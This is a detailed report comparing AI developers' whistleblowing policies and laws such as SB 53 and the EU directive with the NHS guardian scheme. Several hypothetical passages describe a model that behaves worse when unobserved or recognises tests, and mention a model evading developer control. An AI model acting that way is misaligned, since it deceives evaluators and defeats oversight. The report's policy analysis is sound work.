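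| Anonymous reports | Yes, through the outside hotline firm NAVEX | Yes |
| Informal questions about possible breaches | No separate route | Separate route |

The choice of recipients is an improvement, since a researcher who distrusts the officer can now avoid that officer without making an accusation. The promise of a board member may change less than it seems to, because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board and could still be the one who receives a report about the officer, as before.

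Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it substantiates, and keep a record of each report and its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify the board promptly and may tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic has not published deadlines for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation.

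These arrangements give directors more than the yearly report on themes that national NHS policy guarantees a board. But they apply to a narrow set of concerns. AIWI pointed out that the December policy did not cover breaches of the law or other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under unpublished policies. Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments lists two more safety channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest improvements.

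The 2026 rewrite affects what counts as a breach. Under the current rules, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. An employee could report non-compliance if Anthropic skipped the stage at which staff comment on the draft, but there may be no breach to report if Anthropic followed every stage and reached a conclusion she thinks is badly wrong.

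An employee in that position can also comment on the company's draft Risk Reports, a route that may suit alignment concerns better than the hotline. The company asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence in each draft. Their comments go with the report to the chief executive and the officer, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors. A researcher can therefore raise a disagreement with decision-makers without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final report, so she would not be the only person able to see a problem.

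However, this happens when a report is due rather than when a danger arises. The board and the Trust normally see the comments after the executives have approved the report. Their approval is necessary only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. Anthropic also does not promise to answer each comment, which a guardian would press an NHS trust to do.

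Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted the Right to Warn signatories' full proposal. Both let staff report anonymously and approach regulators, and both have some route to the board, but neither names an independent organisation with the expertise to assess a safety concern. An outside company, NAVEX, provides the system for submitting reports to Anthropic, and Anthropic's own executives decide what to do about them.

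### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and developers elsewhere

Outsiders know much less about the other companies. The most recent survey of their arrangements is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence collected up to 3 June.

**Google DeepMind** has no public policy of its own. Google's code of conduct covers both employees and the wider workforce, lists channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. The company gave the institute more detail privately in an earlier survey and reported no changes in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the company's openness about the policy as an example of progress, though the public still cannot read it.

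**Meta** has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only staff can read. In 2026 it told the institute that it was developing a further protocol for AI. Staff could use it to report anonymously any breach of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Every report would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This is the most direct route to AI executives that any of these companies has described, but Meta had not finished the protocol when it answered the survey.

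**xAI** has published no policy, but it has said that employees have protections for raising "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. A concern about how the next model might behave might not count as an imminent threat. xAI described its internal arrangements to the institute in late 2025 but did not answer the 2026 survey.

**The Chinese developers** disclose the least. The institute found no public policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on the subject. Alibaba's code of ethics directs employees to report breaches of the law or the code to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation, but it has no provisions specific to AI. These companies may have unpublished internal rules, so staff may still have a way to report concerns.

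**Mistral**, the leading French developer, says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for reporting "potential issues or fraud concerns". It has not published the policy.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get developers to publish their policies. More than 35 people and organisations signed, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. AIWI ranks companies by how much they disclose. A company at Level 0 says only that it has a policy. At Level 1 the public can read the policy, including who can report, who investigates and how long investigations take. At Level 2 the company also publishes evidence that the system works, such as how many reports it received, what happened to them and how many people left after reporting a concern.

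Anthropic published its policy that December. By AIWI's count, it was the second of six major developers to do so, after OpenAI. By the following June, the Future of Life Institute had found full public policies only from those two. No developer has reached Level 2. Anthropic came closest. It committed to monitoring its system and to internal and external reviews, and it has informally given some figures on the system's use to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

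AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. That seems right, at least for Level 1. Companies in other industries, such as ASML and Heineken, already publish their procedures. Even Level 2 is common in some places. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. An AI developer with a dozen safety reports a year would have to be more careful, since even a short description of a report could reveal who made it. It could publish totals over several years, or let an outside auditor examine the cases and publish only the conclusions.

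The campaign also argues that staff often don't know what their company offers. In interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that a large share did not know of their employer's system or did not understand it. One insider told AIWI that even asking felt uncomfortable. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who trust their employer have less reason to talk to a whistleblower charity, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. But a published policy would help with both the lack of knowledge and the discomfort about asking, because employees could read it at home without asking anyone.

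AIWI also notes that 95% of the retaliation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented involved people who had first reported internally. This figure could deter people from using internal channels, but it does not measure how likely an internal reporter is to suffer retaliation. Most people report internally first, and an employer can only punish someone it suspects of having reported, so someone who goes quietly to the regulator will rarely appear among the cases.

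### How the policies score

The Future of Life Institute has graded these arrangements three times on a scale from 0 to 10. The July 2025 figures come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), the November 2025 figures from its next scoring sheet, and the July 2026 figures from its latest index.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
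| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the latest edition, graders scored each company on 29 items in five categories: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI. They took most of the items from the EU whistleblower directive, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. A company gets zero for any item the graders have no information about. Judging by the published numbers, the overall score is the average of the five category averages, so the four AI items count for as much as the eight on reporting channels.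 In July 2025, the institute gave ISO 37002 itself a score of 8.35.

The scores are based on documents and survey answers, so a company can raise its score by disclosing more. Meta is the clearest example. It was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer the institute's survey in late 2025, and it scored 2.2. It answered in 2026 and scored 4.7. Its score for AI-specific provisions rose from 0 to 8 while it was still developing its AI reporting protocol. Some of its arrangements may also have improved, but the scores don't show how much of the increase came from disclosure alone.

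The differences between the top three companies are too small to mean anything, partly because the 2026 sheet contains apparent mistakes:

- Google has 10 on all four AI items, yet the sheet gives its average for them as 9. With the right average, its overall score would be 5.8, the highest of all.
- OpenAI has 0 for anonymous two-way communication with investigators, down from 10 in November. Its January policy describes exactly this feature in the Integrity Line. With a 10 restored, OpenAI would have 5.6 overall.

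OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its policy sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. The deadlines do not cover alignment concerns, which most need a quick answer.

The sheet is more useful for showing what the whole industry lacks. Every company scores 0 for checking on people who report concerns for at least a year after an investigation, for measuring how well its system works, and for having an outsider certify that system. Only Google scores any marks for letting people appeal an outcome. Some companies may have good practices they haven't made public, but they had the chance to describe them in the survey.

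A company with a good policy can also mistreat people who speak up. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but judged that the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### What California requires

California, where most of the leading American developers are based, has required some of this by law since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. None of these developers may retaliate, but only large ones must run an internal reporting process. Vensure, an employment services firm, gives the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue.

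SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which can be one where a model evades its developer's control.

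A large developer's internal process must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that they have found either of these. The person who reported gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a report.

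A covered employee can instead report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority without trying the internal process first. The law protects that disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation. An employee who sues over retaliation and wins can recover legal fees, according to CalMatters.

For the people it covers, SB 53 is stronger than the published company policies in one respect. It requires monthly updates for a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk through the internal process, while OpenAI's policy sets no schedule for updates on safety concerns. OpenAI may well provide the monthly updates under internal procedures. But its public policy mentions SB 53 only in describing what staff can report to the Attorney General, so employees who relied on it would not learn of their right to these updates.

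SB 53 also makes some of the companies' own promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a test in its framework may be reporting a violation of the law. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Its published reporting policy covers the scaling policy, but the legal protection for reporting broken promises applies to the compliance framework. Staff would need to know which document a missed test falls under, unless Anthropic accepted reports about both through the same channel.

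The law does not cover an engineer who sees something alarming but has no safety duties, although California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected breach of SB 53. It also requires the danger to be "specific", which is hard to show when the concern is a prediction about how a model will behave after more training. Transformer noted that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for what they could disclose.

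SB 53 should produce some public data from January 2027, when the Attorney General must start issuing an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The totals will not include reports that stay inside the companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, SB 315 in Illinois has matching provisions on retaliation, anonymous reporting and monthly updates.

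### What the European Union requires

European rules cover more people and set firmer deadlines. Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, requires private employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel under an impartial person or department. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback on what it has done within three months of the acknowledgement. Workers can also go directly to a public authority. The directive also protects contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders, suppliers and people who help someone report.

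The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff lists the main conditions: the person has already reported and nobody took appropriate action in time, reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or has good reason to fear that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that evidence would disappear. A researcher in Paris may therefore have legal protection for talking to a journalist when a colleague in San Francisco would not.

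But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, and AI safety was not originally one of them. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to infringements of the Act, with a scheduled start date of 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reports that the company never carried out a required evaluation should now have the directive's protection, but one who reports that the company drew the wrong conclusion from a properly conducted evaluation has a weaker claim to it, much as at Anthropic.

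In November 2025 the EU also opened a secure online tool for reporting AI Act concerns to officials. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act encourages companies to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year and to make it easy to find, for example by publishing it. Signing the code is voluntary, and the code lists publishing the policy as only one example of a healthy risk culture.

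The United Kingdom left the EU without writing the directive into national law, which member states had until December 2021 to do. Transformer wrongly reports that many of the directive's protections remain valid in the UK because the EU passed it before Brexit. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters depend instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act. Francis found that the Act's help came too late for many NHS workers.

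### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The most advanced proposal in late 2025 was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced that May with some support from both parties. At the end of 2025, Transformer judged new federal protections unlikely to pass soon, because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

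Existing federal law helps in some cases. For example, an employee who believes that an AI company has misled its investors about safety can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law may protect her if she does. But she has to present her safety concern as a financial one, and some concerns can't be presented that way.

A new law could have the same problem. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that rules based on violations of existing law might not protect people who warn of catastrophic risks. He thought wording about danger to public health would cover more, but he was less sure it would cover unfamiliar risks such as an AI system's growing power to persuade. The Right to Warn signatories had similarly complained that the law best protects people who report a broken rule, and that no rules covered many of the dangers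 they had in mind.

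## Which concerns get in, and from whom

NHS workers can go to a guardian with any problem that makes it harder to look after patients or that troubles them at work, even if they don't allege that anyone broke a rule. Few whistleblower laws cover so much. The guardians' records show fairly well what concerns people bring to a channel like this, but much less well who stays away.

### What people bring to guardians

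The final annual report from the National Guardian's Office lists the main themes of the cases from April to September 2025:

| Theme | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate attitudes or behaviours | 7,535 | 41.6% |
| Worker safety or wellbeing | 7,097 | 39.2% |
| Bullying or harassment | 3,202 | 17.7% |
| Patient safety or quality | 3,083 | 17.0% |

One case can have several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

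Patient safety used to make up much more of the work. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026), it featured in 32.0% of cases in 2017/18 and 17.5% in 2025/26. The number of patient safety cases still almost tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618, but other cases grew faster. New categories explain little of the fall in the share. Figures for worker safety begin in 2021/22 and those for inappropriate behaviour a year later, but patient safety had already dropped to 18.0% of cases by 2020/21. (The new behaviour category probably did take cases from bullying, which fell from 31.8% to 21.8% in the year it appeared.)

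A route that accepts everything tends to fill with workplace grievances because they are common and personal. A hostile manager can make someone miserable every day, while a weak safety check may harm nobody for months. Clinical staff can also report some safety problems, such as a faulty pump, through incident reports instead of going to a guardian. Company hotlines receive a similar mix. Human resources complaints made up 55% of reports in 2024 to clients of Safecall, a firm that runs such hotlines, according to HRreview's *Whistleblowing reports ‘reach record levels’ as employee confidence grows*. Stubben and Welch found almost exactly the same share in their American data.

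Defenders of the open route reply that behaviour and safety problems are linked. The National Guardian's Office wrote that the case themes reinforce the "critical link between staff experience and patient outcomes". But the published totals can't show such a link, because they would be the same whether all 3,083 patient safety cases also involved bad behaviour or none did. Publishing the number of cases with both themes would have helped.

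Workers' own accounts are better evidence. In the National Guardian's Office's *Temporary Workers, Permanent Voices* (2026), one worker described pressure to go to units where she and her colleagues did not feel competent, under threat of getting no more bookings. A complaint about that would concern both bullying and patient safety. Another recalled the attitude of permanent staff as "Who are you to tell us how to do our job". A worker who gets that response may not report later errors, such as a wrong dose.

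There is a good case for accepting grievances, but a weak one for handling every concern the same way. A quarrel over the rota and a report of a fault that could cause an overdose need different experts and different deadlines. If a guardian's 40 open cases matched the NHS proportions, about seven would involve patient safety, and the guardian would need to find those quickly.

Similarly, if a team lead at an AI developer mocks people who log failed tests, a human resources investigator may see only rudeness. Someone who knows the work would also ask whether the team's clean test results are real.

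### Doctors and nurses

Relative to the number who took part in the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, doctors use guardians slightly more than nurses do. In 2025/26, guardians received 10,446 cases from registered nurses and midwives and 2,610 from doctors and dentists, a ratio of four to one. The survey had 219,563 responses from nurses and midwives and 50,114 from doctors and dentists, a ratio of 4.4 to one. This comparison is rough, because doctors may be less willing than nurses to fill in surveys. If so, the survey undercounts them, and they may be underrepresented among guardians' cases.

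Some doctors do keep quiet. Doctors' Association UK's *Speaking out should not put doctors' careers at risk* (2026) gives some of the results of a General Medical Council survey of two groups of doctors who are neither consultants nor in formal training posts. Among those who had chosen not to report bullying or discrimination where they worked, 67% thought reporting would make no difference, and more than half feared consequences for their careers or their relationships with colleagues. They most often identified consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, as the source of the bullying.

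The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust has tried to reach reluctant groups through their own colleagues. It has 16 "champions", about one for every thousand staff, drawn from clinical, administrative and facilities teams. They promote the service and help colleagues contact the guardian. They receive training and regular debriefs, and follow a flow sheet they helped design for escalating concerns safely.

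The trust's lead guardian and her deputy report that medical staff now speak up more often, and that the champion for estates and facilities uncovered problems among porters that nobody had noticed. They give no figures for either claim, and they are describing their own service. Cases raised by doctors and dentists also rose by 6% across England in 2025/26, while total cases fell by 1%, so the increase among the trust's medical staff may just reflect the national trend.

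Champions would still be cheap for an AI developer to try. An engineer who isn't sure whether an odd result matters could ask a champion who understands the work before deciding whether to make a report. In a team of ten, however, everyone might notice who goes to see the champion, so it would be better if staff could choose one from another team.

### Temporary workers

The National Guardian's Office carried out its review of temporary workers from May to November 2025. It read existing research and policy, then ran a survey, focus groups and interviews, and finally tested its conclusions with national bodies. The review covered agency workers and "bank-only" staff, who take NHS shifts as needed and have no permanent NHS post. It left out locum doctors, so we can't tell from it whether temporary doctors speak up.

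The survey drew 895 responses, of which 536 answered at least one question about speaking up. The best-known result is that 60.4% of the 384 people who answered the question said temporary workers have no voice in the NHS. The question was about temporary workers in general, but the office's annual report later presented the result as the share who felt that they themselves had no voice. Asked about their own experience, 46.3% of 365 people said they had wanted to speak up at work and felt unable to. Among ethnic groups other than White British, the figure was 54.7%.

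Only 27.5% of these respondents were confident that their organisation would address a concern, compared with 49.5% in the main 2024 staff survey and 51.5% in a separate national survey of bank staff. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond to the review. The review and the bank survey may also have reached different groups, because the bank survey omits agency workers and people on external banks, while about 85% of the review's respondents belonged to NHS Professionals, an outside staffing provider.

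The accounts of how temporary workers lose out are more useful than the percentages. A trust can stop using someone who takes single shifts without dismissing her. As one worker put it, "they just have to not book you". Nobody has to give a reason, so she may never be able to prove why the work stopped. An investigation can also cost her wages, since she earns only when she works.

Many temporary workers also can't easily find the guardian. The guardian's details are mostly on the intranet, which these workers often have little access to, and 30.3% of those asked did not know the role existed. Only 23 respondents had ever approached a guardian. Their managers may not think to ask them what they saw. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body examined 30 reports on serious incidents and found 18 in which investigators had not interviewed the temporary workers involved.

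The National Guardian's Office recommended that trusts record why they pause or withdraw someone's assignments and check shift data for signs that people were treated worse after speaking up. This is sensible because this kind of retaliation otherwise leaves no trace.

### Overseas-trained staff

The National Guardian's Office's *Review of the speaking up experiences of overseas-trained workers in England* (2025) reports that these workers hesitate to raise matters such as patient safety because they fear losing the right to work in the UK. The office interviewed, surveyed and held focus groups with more than 850 overseas-trained workers and 150 guardians. It did this between April and November 2024, after a review of existing research, according to the Society of Radiographers' *SoR to support implementation of overseas trained workers review recommendations* (2025).

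The fear has a basis in immigration rules. TBIJ's *Visa system forces care workers to stay silent on rape and abuse* (2024) explains that a sponsored worker who loses her job has at most 60 days from when the Home Office contacts her to find a new sponsor or leave the country. That investigation was about social care, where some workers also live in housing their employer owns. A hospital nurse may be less exposed, but her visa still depends on having a sponsor.

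Workers who fear for their visas can still trust their employer to act on concerns. In the 2025 staff survey, internationally recruited workers were more confident than their UK-recruited colleagues that their organisation would respond to concerns. A nurse might expect her employer to fix faulty pumps but decide that she can't risk being the person who complained. A developer that measured only confidence in its response could miss this fear.

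Managers may not know how to support overseas-trained staff. HSJ (2025) reported that only 16.9% of the guardians surveyed for the review said their organisation trained managers to do this, and that more than half did not know whether such training existed.

### Anonymity in large and small groups

Most people who go to a guardian give their name, even though anonymity could protect those who fear detriment. From April to September 2025, 2,217 cases (12.2%) were anonymous. The annual share fell from 17.7% in 2017/18 to 9.4% in 2022/23, then rose to 12.4% in 2025/26. The rise could mean that fear has grown or that anonymous reporting has become easier, but the figures don't show which.

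Anonymity seems to be more common when people report to a regulator. About 30% of those who contacted the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in the first quarter of 2026 did not share their identity, according to FIN's *FCA publishes latest whistleblowing data*.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Four of the 30 people (13%) sought anonymity, a share close to the NHS figure. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed.

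The match with the NHS is a coincidence. Guardians count every case that reaches them, however minor, while the sample contains only people who became well known, and Beri and Baker point out that anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval also runs from about 5% to 30%. It would be a mistake to conclude from either figure that few people need anonymity. Between 57% and 67% of the people in the sample suffered retaliation. (The range allows for cases with missing information.)

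Some employees have good reason to give their names when they raise a concern. Beri and Baker note that an employer who punishes a known whistleblower may attract attention. An employee who reported anonymously may also find it hard to prove that her employer knew she had made the report.

Most of the 30 cases involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Anonymity is much weaker in a small team. Suppose only a team lead and four colleagues have seen an evaluation result suggesting that a model behaves worse when it appears to be unobserved. The lead leaves the result out of the release report, and one of the four complains anonymously. When an investigator asks about the missing result, the lead will know that one of those four reported it.

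If the lead has narrowed the reporter down to four people and has no other clue, each has a 25% chance of being the reporter. If one of them objected at last week's meeting, and the lead thinks he is ten times as likely to have complained as each of the other three, the probability that it was him is 10 out of 13, or 77%. If the lead is wrong, a colleague could suffer for a report he never made.

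Two-way anonymous messaging lets a reporter hide her name and still learn what the company decided. She gets a private mailbox through which an investigator can ask questions and send updates. This helps a lot with technical concerns, because a first report rarely contains everything an expert needs. The investigator can ask, for example, which version of the model she tested.

An anonymous reporting form can't hide what an employee's answers reveal about her. If only five people could have raised the concern, naming the model version may show which of them she is. Attaching the test result may be riskier, since the company's systems may record who downloaded it. Her writing style or the details she knows could also identify her.

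The company could also reduce the risk by having compliance ask every team for all its evaluation results before a release, so that asking about a missing result doesn't single anyone out. It could also let more people see the results. If 50 people including the lead had seen this result, and the man who objected was still ten times as likely to have reported it as anyone else, the probability that he was the reporter would fall from 77% to about 17%. Wider access makes leaks more likely, so a developer might not want to allow it for its most sensitive work. In that case, it should tell staff plainly that an anonymous report may not stay anonymous.

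### What should count as an alignment concern

Alignment concerns are hard to fit into rules about what a channel accepts, because so many are disputed judgements. A developer could accept any safety concern, accept only breaches of a rule, or set up a separate route for technical dissent. On that last route, a researcher could formally object to a conclusion without accusing anyone of misconduct. The three options would treat the same concerns differently:

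| Concern | Any safety concern | Breaches of a rule | Technical dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team skipped a required test | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, but needs an investigation instead |
| The team ran the test, but the model may have recognised it | Accepted | Usually rejected | Accepted |
| A minor fault may grow with more training | Accepted | Usually rejected | Accepted |
| A team lead mocks people who log failures | Accepted if staff see the link to safety | Accepted if it breaks a conduct rule | Rejected |

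Under a broad definition, such as OpenAI's, an employee does not have to classify her own concern, which she may not be able to do until someone has looked into it. But almost any problem can then come in, as in the NHS, and the people who receive reports may have more experience with grievances than with model evaluations.

Defining a concern as a breach of the rules, as Anthropic's published reporting policy does, gives investigators a question they can answer, such as whether a team ran a required test. But the developer usually writes the rules, and if its policy requires only "appropriate testing", almost nothing counts as a breach.

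A technical-dissent route fits disputed predictions best. A researcher could write down what she observed, what she expects the model to do and which result would change her mind, so that someone could check the prediction. Staff comments on Anthropic's draft Risk Reports already serve part of this purpose, but a researcher should be able to object whenever she finds a problem.

An employee should not have to be confident that a concern is right before raising it. If there is a one in ten chance that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, nine out of ten such warnings will be false alarms, but they may still be well worth having when a check takes a few days and a missed problem could be very serious. A reporting form that requires proof would keep out the early warnings a developer most needs.

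A technical-dissent process suits people who are willing to give their names, because a detailed argument about an evaluation often identifies its author. Managers could also relabel a report of a hidden test result as a "difference of opinion" to avoid an investigation. It is probably best to have a single channel that accepts a broad range of concerns and passes technical disagreements to the dissent process. The reporter should have the right to say that her complaint is about misconduct, even if a manager disagrees.

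### Contractors, visa holders and outside evaluators

Contractors who write or grade model responses may see worrying behaviour before any employee does. Like the temporary NHS workers, they may have no access to the intranet page that explains how to report it, and the company can stop giving them work. A developer could put the reporting address in every contract and on the screen where contractors work. If it ends the assignment of a contractor who has raised a concern, it should also record why. If a staffing agency employs the contractor, the agency and the developer need to agree who will respond to a concern, or each may assume the other has.

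Researchers on work visas usually earn far more than nurses, but a sponsored researcher at a London AI lab who loses her job also has to find a new sponsor quickly. The company could promise to keep her employed and sponsored while it investigates her report, unless there is separate evidence of serious misconduct. It could also pay for an independent immigration lawyer. Beri and Baker suggest that the US government could offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help the authorities with an investigation. That might help someone who goes to the government, but not someone who wants to settle the matter inside the company.

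Outside evaluators, who test models for developers, have their own employer and more freedom to disagree, but they often depend on the developer for access to the next model. A developer that dislikes their findings can give them less time or weaker access without dismissing anyone, much as a ward can stop booking a temporary nurse. There is little evidence on how often such people speak up. Only two of the 30 in Beri and Baker's sample were definitely outsiders, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich.

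An evaluator's only contact at a developer may be the manager whose release depends on the test results. The evaluator's contract could name someone outside the team that ordered the tests to receive disputed findings, and let the evaluator contact that person directly. It should also require the developer to give written reasons if it cuts off the evaluator's access after a critical finding.

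## Who receives the concern, and how independent they are

Anyone with a concern, including an outside evaluator, depends on the person who receives it. That person may have to press the matter on the leaders who set her pay and decide whether she keeps her job. This is the main weakness of the guardian design, because a trust employs, pays and appraises its own guardian, whose job is to tell its leaders things they may not want to hear.

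Independence has several parts, and a guardian can have some without the others. It depends on who appoints her, who manages her, what other jobs she holds, how much time and money she has, whether she can reach the board directly, and how easily the trust can remove her. For example, a guardian who can see the chief executive on any day may have only four hours a week to find out what she should raise.

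The most detailed evidence comes from Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*, a study of the scheme's early years, which had public funding from the National Institute for Health and Care Research. They interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, then spent three months in each of six trusts (given invented names), where they interviewed 109 people and observed meetings for about 240 hours. People who liked the scheme may have been more willing to take part, so the findings could be slightly too favourable.

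### Appointment and line management

Of the 87 guardians, 54 got the job through a formal competition. The other 33 got it through a closed process, often after a senior manager approached them. One new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was also the guardian. A few trusts asked their staff how to fill the role. In each case, staff wanted a full-time post advertised outside the trust, and an outsider got the job.

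Open competition seems to have become more common since then. The National Guardian's Office's *Listening to Guardians* (2023) reports a survey that 368 of 950 invited guardians answered. Among those in NHS trusts, 92% said they had won the role in a fair and open competition, compared with 65% elsewhere. One of the others wrote, "I was not given much choice in the matter".

Even when the guardian is appointed through a fair competition, a trust's leaders choose the person who will challenge them, and they may prefer someone they know. At the trust that Jones and colleagues call Olympia, the guardian was a former senior manager who had written the job description herself. She was experienced and well liked, and staff often thanked her. But she told the researchers that seriously challenging senior leaders felt "a bit scary" and "could mean being out of a job within a year".

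The researchers gave their highest rating for independence to a trust they call Providence. Its guardian had no background in management, to the point of having to ask in a meeting what "comms" meant, and therefore had no old loyalties to the executives. The trust's leaders also encouraged the guardian to follow the national guidance rather than the leaders' own priorities. Unlike an insider, however, a newcomer has to learn whom to call and which excuses to doubt. At another trust, Concord, the guardian was also an outsider to management but had little support or direction, and became isolated.

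The choice of the guardian's line manager matters too. NHS Blood and Transplant moved its guardian service out of its human resources directorate in April 2025 to reflect the role's independence (NHSBT, 2025). Staff often complain about how human resources has handled something, so a guardian who works there may have to challenge her own department. At a trust called Montgomery, human resources and line managers passed one case back and forth for two years while the guardian kept following it up.

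But moving the guardian does not entirely remove the conflict. NHSBT's guardians now come under the director of quality and governance, who may be responsible for some of the safety problems that staff report. Staff will sometimes have concerns about the department the recipient works in, whichever one it is, so they need a second recipient in another part of the organisation.

### Time and second jobs

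Most trusts gave the role very little time at first. Of the 87 guardians Jones and colleagues interviewed, 44 had a day a week or less for the role and only 11 did it full time. Fifty-nine of the 87 spent the rest of the week in another job.

Many coped by working unpaid hours or neglecting their other job. One guardian whose trust paid for three days a week usually worked four and a half. Another said, "I end up doing two jobs badly". More than half of those with a day or less still said they fully or mostly met the role's requirements, but this often meant only answering individual concerns, with no time to visit wards, look for patterns across cases or tell staff that the role existed.

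Some guardians deliberately did not publicise the service. One, who had no time set aside for the role, had "made no effort to advertise" it because more cases would have been unmanageable. A low number of cases can therefore mean that the recipient is too busy to encourage more.

Montgomery's leaders missed this possibility. Their guardian had six hours a week for the role, alongside a busy clinical job, and received about four concerns a quarter. The leaders took the low number as a sign that staff were settling problems through other routes. But when the guardian began touring the wards, staff on the first two raised so many concerns that she had to cancel the rest of the tour.

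The 2023 survey by the National Guardian's Office similarly found that in organisations that had reported no cases for a year, no guardian had more than one day a week for the role. This doesn't prove that lack of time was the reason, since some of these organisations may be very small. One guardian at a small organisation said that two days a month was more than enough.

Conditions have improved, though unevenly:

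| Share of guardians who answered the survey | 2018/19 | 2021/22 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had some ring-fenced time | 58% | 66% | 70% |
| Also had another role | 88% | 69% | 66% |

By the 2023 survey, 84% of guardians in NHS trusts had some ring-fenced time, meaning working hours that other duties may not take, and 40% had more than four days a week. The National Guardian's Office reported that trusts appointed more full-time guardians in 2024/25. However, its *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025) reports that many guardians in the 2025 survey still lacked enough ring-fenced time.

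Protected time appears to help guardians do their job. Among guardians who were the only one in their organisation, 66% of those with some protected time were confident that they met workers' needs, compared with 45% of those with none. Organisations that protect a guardian's time may also be better at listening, so protected time may not explain the whole difference.

A guardian's second job can be useful. A guardian who is also a clinician has more credibility when a nurse raises a clinical concern. One guardian who also advised on equality saw reports of bullying that would not otherwise have reached her, and could compare them with her cases as guardian. A guardian who is a senior manager may get a quick reply where a junior guardian gets none. But one senior guardian told Jones and colleagues that some staff thought the guardian too senior to approach.

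The greater danger is a conflict between a guardian's two jobs. Some guardians also worked in human resources, and others had board-level responsibilities. A director of nursing who is also the guardian might receive a nurse's complaint about staffing, for which the director is responsible. She would then have to investigate her own decision or ask a colleague to do it, and the nurse might never have complained if she had known who would read the complaint.

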